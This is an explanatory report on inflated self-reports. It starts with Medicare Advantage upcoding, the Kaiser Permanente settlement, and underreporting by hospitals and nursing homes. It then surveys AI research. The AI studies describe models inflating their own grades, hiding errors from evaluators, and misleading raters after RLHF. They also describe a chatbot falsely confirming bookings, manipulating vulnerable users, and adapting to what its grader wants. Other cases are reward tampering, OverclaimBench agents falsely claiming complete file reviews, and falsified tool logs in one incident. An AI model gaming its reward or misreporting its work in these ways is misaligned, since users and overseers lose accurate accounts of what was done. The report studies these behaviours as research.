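Insurers have two main ways to add diagnoses that doctors did not put on a bill. In a *chart review*, the insurer or a contractor searches medical records for illnesses missing from the original codes. In a *health risk assessment*, someone asks a member about their health and may examine them, often at home. The insurer can submit the diagnoses even if nobody treats the conditions that year.

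Chart reviews and home visits can both be useful. A chart review might correct a clerk's omission, and a nurse visiting a patient at home might notice an untreated illness. But as Geruso and Layton point out, an insurer will pay a contractor $1 to find codes that bring in $1.50, whether or not the search helps the patient. Often neither the patient nor the doctor learns that the insurer has added a diagnosis. CMS has raised a similar concern about home assessments, which are often done by outside contractors who have no connection with the patient's usual doctor and do not arrange further care.

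The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated in 2019 that insurers received $6.7 billion for 2017 from diagnoses that appeared in chart reviews but in no record of a service that year. More than 99% of the chart reviews examined added diagnoses rather than removing them. In 2024, the inspector general estimated that insurers received $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments and related chart reviews. The two estimates overlap in what they count, so they cannot be added together. Neither is an estimate of false diagnoses, because the absence of any other record means either that the patient did not have the illness or that a real and possibly serious illness went untreated.

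KFF found that chart reviews increased the payment for one in six Medicare Advantage members. About a third of the diagnoses that insurers added through chart reviews in 2022 were not linked to a particular visit. CMS will stop counting these diagnoses in 2027, but insurers could respond by working harder to link diagnoses to visits. Correa and Patil report in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that companies already sell training, coding manuals and specialised AI to help insurers adapt to the current formula.

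An insurer that searches medical records for missing diagnoses can inflate the number it reports even if every diagnosis it adds is true. Suppose its members have 500 payable conditions. Their doctors record 460 of them and mistakenly record 40 that the members don't have, so the total is correct. The insurer then searches only for missing conditions and finds all 40. It now reports 540 conditions, 8% too many. If it had also looked for mistakes and removed the 40 false entries, it would have reported 500.

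An auditor who examines only the added diagnoses could find them all valid and still miss the inflation, because the bias comes from what the insurer chose not to look for. The Justice Department's complaint against UnitedHealth alleged that the company reviewed patients' charts for diagnoses to add but left unsupported codes in place.

### The Kaiser Permanente settlement

In January 2026, affiliates of the American health-care group Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle a case about diagnoses that doctors had added after seeing patients. Kaiser has its own insurance plans and close ties to the medical groups that treat their members. In Geruso and Layton's data, scores are highest where insurers and doctors are integrated in this way.

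The Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes an alleged scheme that ran from 2009 to 2018 in California and Colorado. Kaiser allegedly searched patients' histories for conditions it had not yet submitted for payment, then sent doctors "queries" urging them to add the diagnoses to the record of an earlier visit in a note called an addendum. Doctors often did so months after the visit, and sometimes more than a year after.

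The government also alleged that Kaiser set targets for individual doctors and facilities, singled out those that fell behind and tied bonuses to the results. According to the Justice Department, Kaiser ignored warnings from its own doctors and from audits by its compliance office.

Medicare requires a face-to-face visit to support each diagnosis. For an outpatient visit, the condition must also have required or affected the patient's care at that visit, so a correct diagnosis can still be invalid for payment. The government's main complaint was that doctors had added conditions they had not considered or dealt with during the visit. Ronda Osinek, who trained Kaiser's doctors in coding and filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2013, also alleged that some of the added conditions did not exist, according to KFF Health News.

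Kaiser did not admit wrongdoing or liability. It said it settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of a trial, and described the case as a dispute over how to interpret documentation requirements, according to the Associated Press' *Kaiser affiliates will pay $556M to settle a lawsuit alleging Medicare fraud* (2026). Kaiser Permanente (2022) had earlier defended its practices as good-faith interpretations of the rules. The Justice Department said in its announcement that the claims are "allegations only" and that nobody has determined liability. Osinek and another former employee, the physician James Taylor, will share $95 million of the settlement.

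The settlement doesn't show how many of the added diagnoses were false. Its size reflects what both sides expected from a trial as well as the harm they thought had occurred. The allegations are more useful for showing how a company can produce many diagnoses by choosing which patient histories to search and which doctors to reward, without telling anyone to invent an illness.

### Could the added diagnoses be true?

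Insurers can argue that traditional Medicare records too few diagnoses. Doctors need to list only those that support the services they bill for, so they may leave out a chronic illness they did not treat. If a private plan records that illness, the patient's record is more complete, and a doctor who knows about it may avoid a harmful prescription or arrange treatment earlier. MedPAC accepts that more complete documentation accounts for some of the higher coding intensity in private plans.

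Part of the disagreement is about the word "upcoding". Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, quotes a definition that counts any coding at a higher level of complexity than a patient would receive if coding did not affect payment, so a true diagnosis could qualify. Geruso and Layton also use the word broadly, for the whole difference in coding between private plans and traditional Medicare. Their 6.4% therefore estimates extra coding intensity, not false diagnoses.

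Geruso and Layton considered measuring risk scores against a complete and objective examination of each patient, but even that would leave doubtful cases. A patient's blood sugar may cross the threshold for diabetes several times in a year, and medical associations revise such thresholds. Geruso and Layton also argue that recording every diagnosis isn't necessarily worth the money. If an insurer spends $100 to find a diagnosis that is worth $20 to the patient, the search is wasteful even when the diagnosis is correct, but the insurer will still search if the code brings in enough money.

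One way to test the insurers' defence is to see whether patients receive treatment for the illnesses on their records. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* does this with a 20% sample of Medicare Advantage claims from 2019. It looks at people who had switched from traditional Medicare, compares insurers' contracts in the same areas, and ranks the contracts by their statistically adjusted rates of recorded diagnoses. Members of contracts with high rates less often received the procedures and prescriptions relevant to their diagnoses.

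This finding has at least two possible explanations. Some of the recorded illnesses may have been absent or too mild to need treatment, or the plans that record the most diagnoses may also restrict care most tightly. Plans dominated by health maintenance organisations, which often try to limit the services members use, ranked higher than those with looser networks. The finding weakens the claim that extra diagnoses generally lead to better care, but it can't show that a particular diagnosis is false.

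### Outcomes that providers report about themselves

Payers use diagnoses mostly to judge how ill a patient is. They also use providers' reports to judge the quality of treatment, and a provider may gain by leaving an event out of a report or changing its date.

*Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Hu, Chou and Wang, 2016) describes a rule that took effect in October 2008, when Medicare stopped moving patients into a better-paid group because of certain preventable complications acquired in hospital. The same complication can still raise the payment if the patient had it on arrival, and the hospital itself records whether the patient did. For example, if a stay earns $4,900 without complications and a qualifying infection counts as a major complication, the hospital receives $9,800 if the infection was "present on admission" and $4,900 if the patient caught it on the ward.

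In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (2019), Hamsa Bastani, Joel Goh and Mohsen Bayati looked for hospital-acquired infections that had been reported as present on admission. They compared states with different rules on reporting harmful events in hospitals. Stricter rules make it harder to conceal an infection that began in hospital, but they shouldn't affect how many patients arrive with one. They found contradictions between the reported rates of the two types of infection that strongly suggested relabelling. They estimated that about 10,000 of the 60,000 infections a year that Medicare paid for as present on admission had begun in hospital, at a cost of $200 million. Some of this relabelling may be unintentional, because a doctor who finds an infection on a patient's third day can't always tell when it began.

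Nursing homes can improve their Medicare ratings by not reporting residents' falls. The published ratings take account of how many residents suffer a fall with a major injury, and Medicare relies on the homes' own staff to report these falls. But a resident who breaks a hip usually goes to hospital, and the hospital bills Medicare separately. In *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare* (2020), Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry used hospital bills to identify about 150,000 serious falls. The nursing homes had reported only 57.5% of them. In 2025 the federal inspector general similarly found that homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that caused a major injury and sent a Medicare resident to hospital.

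A family comparing nursing homes may find that the more dangerous one looks safer, as with the two hospitals that inflated their scores unequally. This can happen whether the staff hid falls or kept poor records.

Rehabilitation providers can also exaggerate a patient's improvement by understating the patient's abilities on arrival. Their staff score how well the patient can walk, dress and wash on arrival and again at discharge, and the difference indicates how much the patient has improved. If the true scores are 40 and 60, recording 30 on arrival raises the gain from 20 points to 30. The lower first score may also bring a higher payment, because it suggests that the patient will need more care. In its June 2019 report to Congress, MedPAC questioned whether Medicare should rely on these scores, because payment incentives appeared to influence how providers recorded them.

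Scoring how well a patient functions involves judgement, which makes small exaggerations hard to detect. A patient may be exhausted after the journey from hospital and do much better the next morning. A therapist who always tests new patients when they are tired and departing patients when they are rested can report each result accurately and still overstate the improvement.

The forms of inflation differ in whether they require a false entry:

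| Form | Example | How the provider or insurer gains | Does it require a false entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the severity | A hospital adds a complication that the patient did not have | The patient moves to a better-paid group | Yes |
| Worsen the starting point | A therapist gives a new patient too low a score | The later improvement looks larger, and the payment may rise | No, if the provider times the test to get a low score |
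| Move the event outside the measured period | A hospital records its own infection as present on admission | The infection raises the payment and does not count against the hospital | Yes, about when the infection began |
| Omit the event | A nursing home leaves out a serious fall | Its safety record looks better | No, if staff leave the fall out rather than deny it |
| Search only for facts that pay | An insurer looks for missing diagnoses but not for mistaken ones | The risk score rises | No |

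## What AI models learn when their own reports raise the reward

Researchers can train two copies of the same AI model and let the self-report affect the reward of only one. Any difference in the copies' behavior is then due to either the reward or chance. Researchers who study upcoding can't create two identical hospitals and pay only one based on its own reports, so they look for natural comparisons, such as a change in Medicare's prices.

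### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, ran such an experiment. They first prove a lemma about a model that repeatedly chooses actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. The lemma assumes that one action, a_w, is always available and always earns the full reward of 1. An honest attempt at the task earns at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. Each later reward counts for γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A model that always chooses a_w therefore earns

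1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is the highest possible total. A model that makes one honest attempt and then does as well as possible earns at most

r_task + γ/(1 − γ).

The first total is larger by at least 1 − r_task. For example, with r_task = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 9.8.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, since a model that can always get the maximum reward gains nothing from an action that might earn less. A self-grading model meets the assumptions because it can always give itself a grade of 1. But the lemma only shows which strategy is best, and training might not find it. Africa and Ting call the strategy wireheading, though the model only inflates its grade and doesn't change the code that reads it.

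The experiment has three conditions:

- In the control condition, an outside score of the model's answer sets the reward.
- In the "Honest" condition, the model also grades its own answer, but the outside score still sets the reward.
- In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model's grade is the reward.

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so they differ only in whether the grade counts. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

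On summaries, the self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. Inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so the link to the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation.

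Africa and Ting attribute the other 0.55 to overconfidence that the models show without any incentive. Some of the 0.55 may instead come from the outside score, ROUGE, which is low for a good summary worded differently from the reference. A model that rates a decent summary 0.75 therefore isn't necessarily far wrong.

The 0.37 probably reflects worse work as well as higher grades. If the models in the Honest condition wrote summaries as good as the control's, scoring about 0.20, their average grade must have been about 0.75. Making the grade the reward would then have raised the grade by about 0.2 and lowered the outside score by about 0.15. The lower outside score is unsurprising, because a self-graded reward does not depend on the quality of the summary. In Su's model of an unchecked bonus, the agent likewise claims success and stops making an effort.

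Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed reward is more attractive when a task is ambiguous and success is uncertain. A simpler explanation is that grades are capped, so a model that is right 80% of the time can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.20. When the grade had no effect on the reward, the models showed little or no inflation on film reviews and arithmetic, and sometimes graded themselves too low.

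When their own grades set the reward, Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, but Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. A model can therefore keep doing the task while exaggerating how well it did, as in the version of the lying-cost formula where real improvement and inflation both rise with the reward.

Because only the role of the grade changed, the comparison is good evidence that the reward caused the extra inflation. But it covers only two small models and an exploit that requires just one number. Africa and Ting also warn that removing the grade from the reward might not be enough for a more capable model, which could inflate its grades to influence whether its developer deploys it.

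### Graders who see only part of the work

Developers more often have someone other than the model judge its work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the first model to score well on those predictions. The first model can still influence what the evaluators see, even though it doesn't grade itself.

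*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem using the example of an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. The user sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install the package.

Suppose that an installation succeeds half the time. The user values a success at 10, a failure with a visible error at −4, and a hidden failure at −8, because it takes longer to discover. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is silent, the user thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, so the user values a silent log at 0.25 × (−8) = −2. The agent's choices then have these average values:

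| Agent's choice | True value | Value in the user's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any error | 3 | 3 |
| Try, and hide any error | 1 | 4 |
| Do not try | 0 | −2 |

Training a model on the user's judgements favours hiding errors, even though showing them is better for the user. Hiding errors no longer raises the reward if the user comes to believe that more than half of the logs with no visible errors come from runs where something failed.

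A user who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The best choice is not to try, but the user would score the resulting silent log at −7.2. Trying and showing any error scores −2.6 on average, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail.

Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than the best policy would. They call the second *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the evaluator underestimating its results. They prove that if RLHF prefers a policy that isn't the best one, that policy must show at least one of these problems.

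The reason takes a few lines. Let J(π) be the true average value of a policy π and J_obs(π) its average value in the evaluator's judgement. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

A policy that the evaluator wrongly prefers has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy. The left-hand side is therefore larger for the wrongly preferred policy, so its E⁺ must be higher, its E⁻ must be lower, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always leave the same evidence. It also describes the policy that unlimited feedback would select, so it can't be used to predict how quickly a real model would learn to hide errors.

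Lang and colleagues also simulated a training method that was given exactly what the user believed after seeing each log. In three of four test cases it found the best policy where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the user's feedback couldn't reveal an objection to suppressing them.

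The theorem is about the evidence an agent leaves for the evaluator. Lang and colleagues set aside agents that directly tell people what happened, such as one that manages a person's savings and falsely reports that they are growing.

### Convincing people that wrong answers are right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes more convincing. They asked 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

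For the reading questions, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it once on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site and once on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they first watched evaluators work and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate a hurried evaluator, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests during training, but they counted a program as correct only if it passed every test, 34 on average.

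| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Evaluators' error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. When the reward was based on similar arguments, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. For programs, acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

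The reading model learned to select or invent evidence for its answer. The programming model produced faulty programs that passed all the tests the evaluators wrote, and its code became harder to read. A detection method that examines a model's internal activity did no better than chance on these models, although it had been almost perfect at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

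The study shows that RLHF can raise approval without improving the work. It mainly compares each model before and after training, so it doesn't show how a copy trained on correct answers would have changed over the same period. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. But developers who rely on quick human ratings face the same time limits, and the evaluators' judgements got worse while the ratings appeared to show progress.

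### Learning from users who cannot see the failure

Chatbot users can be easier to mislead than paid evaluators, because they may not see what the chatbot does in other software. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones.

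In one setting, the model tried to book tickets or restaurant tables, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model told a couple that it had reserved a table for their anniversary, even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information. In other conversations, it tried to talk users out of the booking, or ignored the failure and asked for more details.

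A real customer would discover the lie on arriving at the restaurant, but by then the rating has already rewarded it.

Williams and colleagues also tested a therapy chatbot that received notes about each user's character. Only 2% of its simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to these vulnerable users and behave normally with everyone else. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

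Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. In another attempt, a second AI model removed harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from learning to lie, but the assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking, which also avoided bad ratings and was harder to recognise.

The main weakness of the study is that language models played the users. Williams and colleagues accept that real people don't typically give such feedback, but argue that a small minority who did would be enough to cause the problem. Developers do use signals from real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router, which chooses the model that will answer a question, and lists users' preferences among the signals that train it. The router also learns from measured correctness and doesn't write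 the replies, so its incentives differ from the booking assistant's.

### Rewards for confidence and self-agreement

A developer can also train a model without outside judges or known answers by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. The model answers each question many times, and an answer earns 1 point if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The model's own answers are a kind of report about which answer is right.

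Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer can improve accuracy at first. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on seven out of ten questions, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 51% and its average reward is 0.57. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70% and the reward to 1. The model has become more consistent without learning any new facts, and it now always gets three questions wrong. The gap between reward and accuracy has grown from 6 percentage points to 30.

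Accuracy can then collapse, because a model that answers "0" to every question is also perfectly consistent. Suppose a model answers "0" in 20% of its attempts at a hard question, and its other answers vary so much that none is as common. "0" wins the vote, so training rewards it. Because the same model answers every question, it may start to answer "0" to others too. On an easier question, training still rewards the right answer as long as it remains the most common. If "0" overtakes it, training rewards "0" instead, and accuracy can fall towards zero even as the reward returns to its maximum.

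Rewarding a model for the probability it assigns to its own answer carries a similar risk, since a stock reply is easy to predict. In both cases the reward can rise whether the model has become more reliable or just more repetitive, so the developer needs some questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. Rewards that compare a model's stated confidence with the right answer avoid this problem, but they can be used only when the right answer is known.

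### Whether models follow what they think the grader wants

A model might falsely claim success out of a fixed habit, or because it expects the grader to reward the claim. In a developer's honesty test, a model with the habit would also make false claims, while one that adapts to the grader could be truthful whenever it thinks honesty earns points.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* separates these possibilities using copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs. For each belief, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI generated about 4,600 fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents describe a grader and company leadership with opposite preferences, but never show a model acting on that conflict.

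The researchers gave the grader and another authority conflicting preferences because early experiments that changed only one authority's preference gave misleading results. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want that style too, so the researchers could not tell from its response whose approval it sought.

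In the main honesty test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then has to break the promise to complete its programming task. The researchers tested early and late versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering:

| Version | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
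|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so most of the change came from the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a test closer to self-reporting, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

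The researchers also used neutral preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, models sided with the grader more often as training went on. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less, so the late version hadn't simply become more responsive to everything it read. The increase was clear on short programming problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on two other sets the researchers examined separately.

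Swapping the beliefs gives causal evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader affect its honesty, provided the documents changed nothing else important. The evidence that reinforcement learning created this sensitivity is weaker, because it comes from a single training run. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

Results from two other models support the link with training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded both models for passing programming tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. On short programming problems, switching the preference attributed to the grader changed the choice of coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the copy that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned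 editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers weakened the model's internal representation of a grader during training. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that the representation had been helping it score well.

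OpenAI reports in a blog post that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading, rewards and oversight as capability training progressed. The increase appeared in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. This fits the idea that training teaches models to consider the grader, but a model can also mention a grader without acting on the thought, or consider the grader silently.

### How inflation spreads between tasks

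In its 2024 study of reward tampering, Anthropic found that models rewarded for echoing users' political views also altered a checklist to hide unfinished work, before they had been trained on the checklist task. Training models not to flatter users substantially reduced their later tampering with the reward but didn't eliminate it. Broader harmlessness training made no significant difference. Williams and colleagues likewise found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others.

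A developer who removes self-reports from one reward may still see inflated reports on that task, because the model learned to inflate them on other tasks. Smyth and colleagues found that current coding agents frequently overclaim, and they mention growing sensitivity to graders as background. Their measurements fit that explanation, but they tested finished models without varying the training, so which rewards, if any, taught the agents to overclaim can't be determined from their results.

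## How accurate the reports of AI agents and their developers are

Researchers can measure how often an AI agent misreports its work by comparing its final report with the log of what it did. Smyth and colleagues built a test, OverclaimBench, that makes this comparison easy. An agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief, and the log shows which files it looked at.

### Reviews that skip files

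OverclaimBench has five tasks. Three involve code: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing the security of a cloud infrastructure, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, the agent vets mathematical proofs or chooses what a software team should work on next from its backlog. Each task gives the agent a collection of 100 to 519 files. Nothing is broken or missing, and even the largest collection would fill 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models tested. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and include a request to state how it scoped its review.

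Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models, including four with openly available weights, and ran each 20 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

The test of whether an agent looked at a file is lenient. A file counts as touched if the agent's tools return at least one line that appears in no other file, so a single search result can be enough. Files that a helper agent read also count. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compares the agent's report with the list of touched files and classifies each incomplete review by what the agent disclosed.

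| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. A targeted search may be a sensible way to review a large collection, but the user had asked what the review covered, so a report that didn't mention the unread files didn't answer the question.

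The table also gives a minimum for the gaming rate, the share of claimed successes that are false. If all 366 agents that touched every file claimed a complete review, 409 of the 775 claims were false, or about 53%. If some of them made no such claim, the rate was higher. The rate would also rise under a stricter definition of reading, because 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

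Every model misled users, by false claim or omission, in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6's rate was about 76%, but it falls to 9.8% if only explicit claims of a complete review count, which makes Grok look far more honest than Opus 5. Opus 5's rate stays at 59.0% because it always either admitted that the review was incomplete or made a false claim, while Grok usually left this out. A developer that trained a model only to avoid explicit false claims could improve the model's score by teaching it to say less.

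### Defects that the reviews missed

A false claim of completeness does more harm if the skipped files contain something important. Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Before the main test, they checked that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it reported nothing once they had repaired the defect.

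Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Among those that didn't, agents that failed to disclose the gap missed 42.0%, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%. An honest report can therefore accompany the worst review, but the user learns from it that somebody still has to check the remaining files.

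These percentages combine all five tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of skipping files. For example, many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. The results for individual defects are better evidence that reading matters. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the relevant lines and only 1.8% of the others.

An agent can also read a faulty passage without noticing the fault. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, and in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. It reported that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line, but the faulty step was the only one without a justification. The researchers suggest that the model may have recalled the familiar argument instead of checking the one in front of it.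 A test based on which files an agent opened would count this as a complete review.

### Giving part of the work to other agents

Some coding agents can start subagents and give each of them part of a job. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents and kept everything else about the tasks the same.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
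|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough, but the reviews that were still incomplete were more likely to mislead users. This increase was clear among the Claude models. The GPT models already misled users in over 90% of their incomplete reviews without delegation, and delegation did not significantly change that rate.

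A user would still have been better off with delegation. About 276 of the 600 reviews without subagents were misleading, or 46%, compared with about 183, or 31%, when the agent had to use them. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose because delegation eliminated most of the honest admissions, which fell from about 66 to 12, but a smaller share of the misleading reports. Some agents that would have admitted a gap may have completed the review instead.

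Delegation adds another self-report, because the main agent learns what a subagent did largely from the subagent's own account and may pass that account on to the user. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims "without verifying them".

### How far the results apply

OverclaimBench covers only five tasks, which its designers deliberately made demanding. They used large collections and spread the evidence for defects over several files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce misreporting. The results therefore show that current agents often misreport long, tedious reviews, but not how often they misreport their work on ordinary requests. The designers also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could have made the tasks unusually hard for that model or for Anthropic's models generally.

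A Claude model judged whether each report was misleading, including reports by other Claude models. Software had already identified which files the agent touched, so the judge's task was fairly narrow. But it still had to decide whether a vague sentence counted as a claim of completeness or an admission, and another judge might decide differently.

The method also depends on an accurate log, so logs need protection too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the testing organisation METR, which found falsified records of tool use in some transcripts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

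### What users see

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who asked Claude Code to go through 80 files. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand account of one case, though it closely resembles the most common result in OverclaimBench.

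Ryan Greenblatt gave a more detailed account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He used the term *apparent-success-seeking* for a general tendency of AI models to make their work look successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives. In his experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, agents stopped early and claimed to have finished. They tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially where nobody would notice immediately, and then produce a long list of what they had done. If a report mentioned a skipped part at all, it might do so among the limitations, without making clear that the agent had skipped it.

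When Greenblatt asked an agent directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. This suggests that the model had this information available when it wrote the misleading report. It doesn't show that the model planned to deceive anyone, and Greenblatt thinks that learned habits and something like motivated reasoning explain most of the behaviour. Users may get a more accurate answer by asking a specific question than by relying on the agent's report.

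Greenblatt also had separate AI reviewers assess the work. This helped on straightforward tasks, but after reading the write-ups, reviewers sometimes believed an agent had achieved something it had not. Their ratings could reflect real progress surprisingly poorly, partly because runs in which agents cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better.

His account is based on one expert's experience and includes no count of how often each problem occurred. He says that he gives agents unusually difficult, hard-to-check tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods, which makes such problems more common and more visible. He also estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. OverclaimBench tested newer models five months later and still found misleading reports to be common, though its tasks differ from his and the year has not yet ended.

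### Complaints in real coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied ordinary use on a much larger scale, collecting 20,574 logged sessions of developers working with coding agents. They had a language model look for places where a developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. A second pass discarded cases that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

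In 22.58% of the recorded problem episodes, or about 3,640, the agent had misreported the state of its work. For example, an agent might claim that a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that it had not. These episodes affected at most 18% of sessions, even if each occurred in a different session.

Tang and colleagues may have undercounted false reports, because they included only those that a developer objected to in the conversation. They would have missed cases where the developer believed the report or fixed the problem without mentioning it. This is a serious gap, because the most convincing false reports are the least likely to be counted. Yang and colleagues avoided it by looking for unsupported claims in the reports themselves.

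Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per developer message fell. The growing share doesn't mean that agents have become less honest, because false reports could have become rarer even as their share rose. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 70 per thousand messages while the share involving false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to 17.5 per thousand messages.

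Some of the overall rise in the share of inaccurate reports may come from a change in the tools people used. Inaccurate reports made up 26.66% of episodes with agents that developers run from a command line and 20.36% of episodes with agents built into code editors, and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. When the researchers looked at the two groups separately, neither showed an increase that they could distinguish from chance.

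### Tasks that an agent cannot complete

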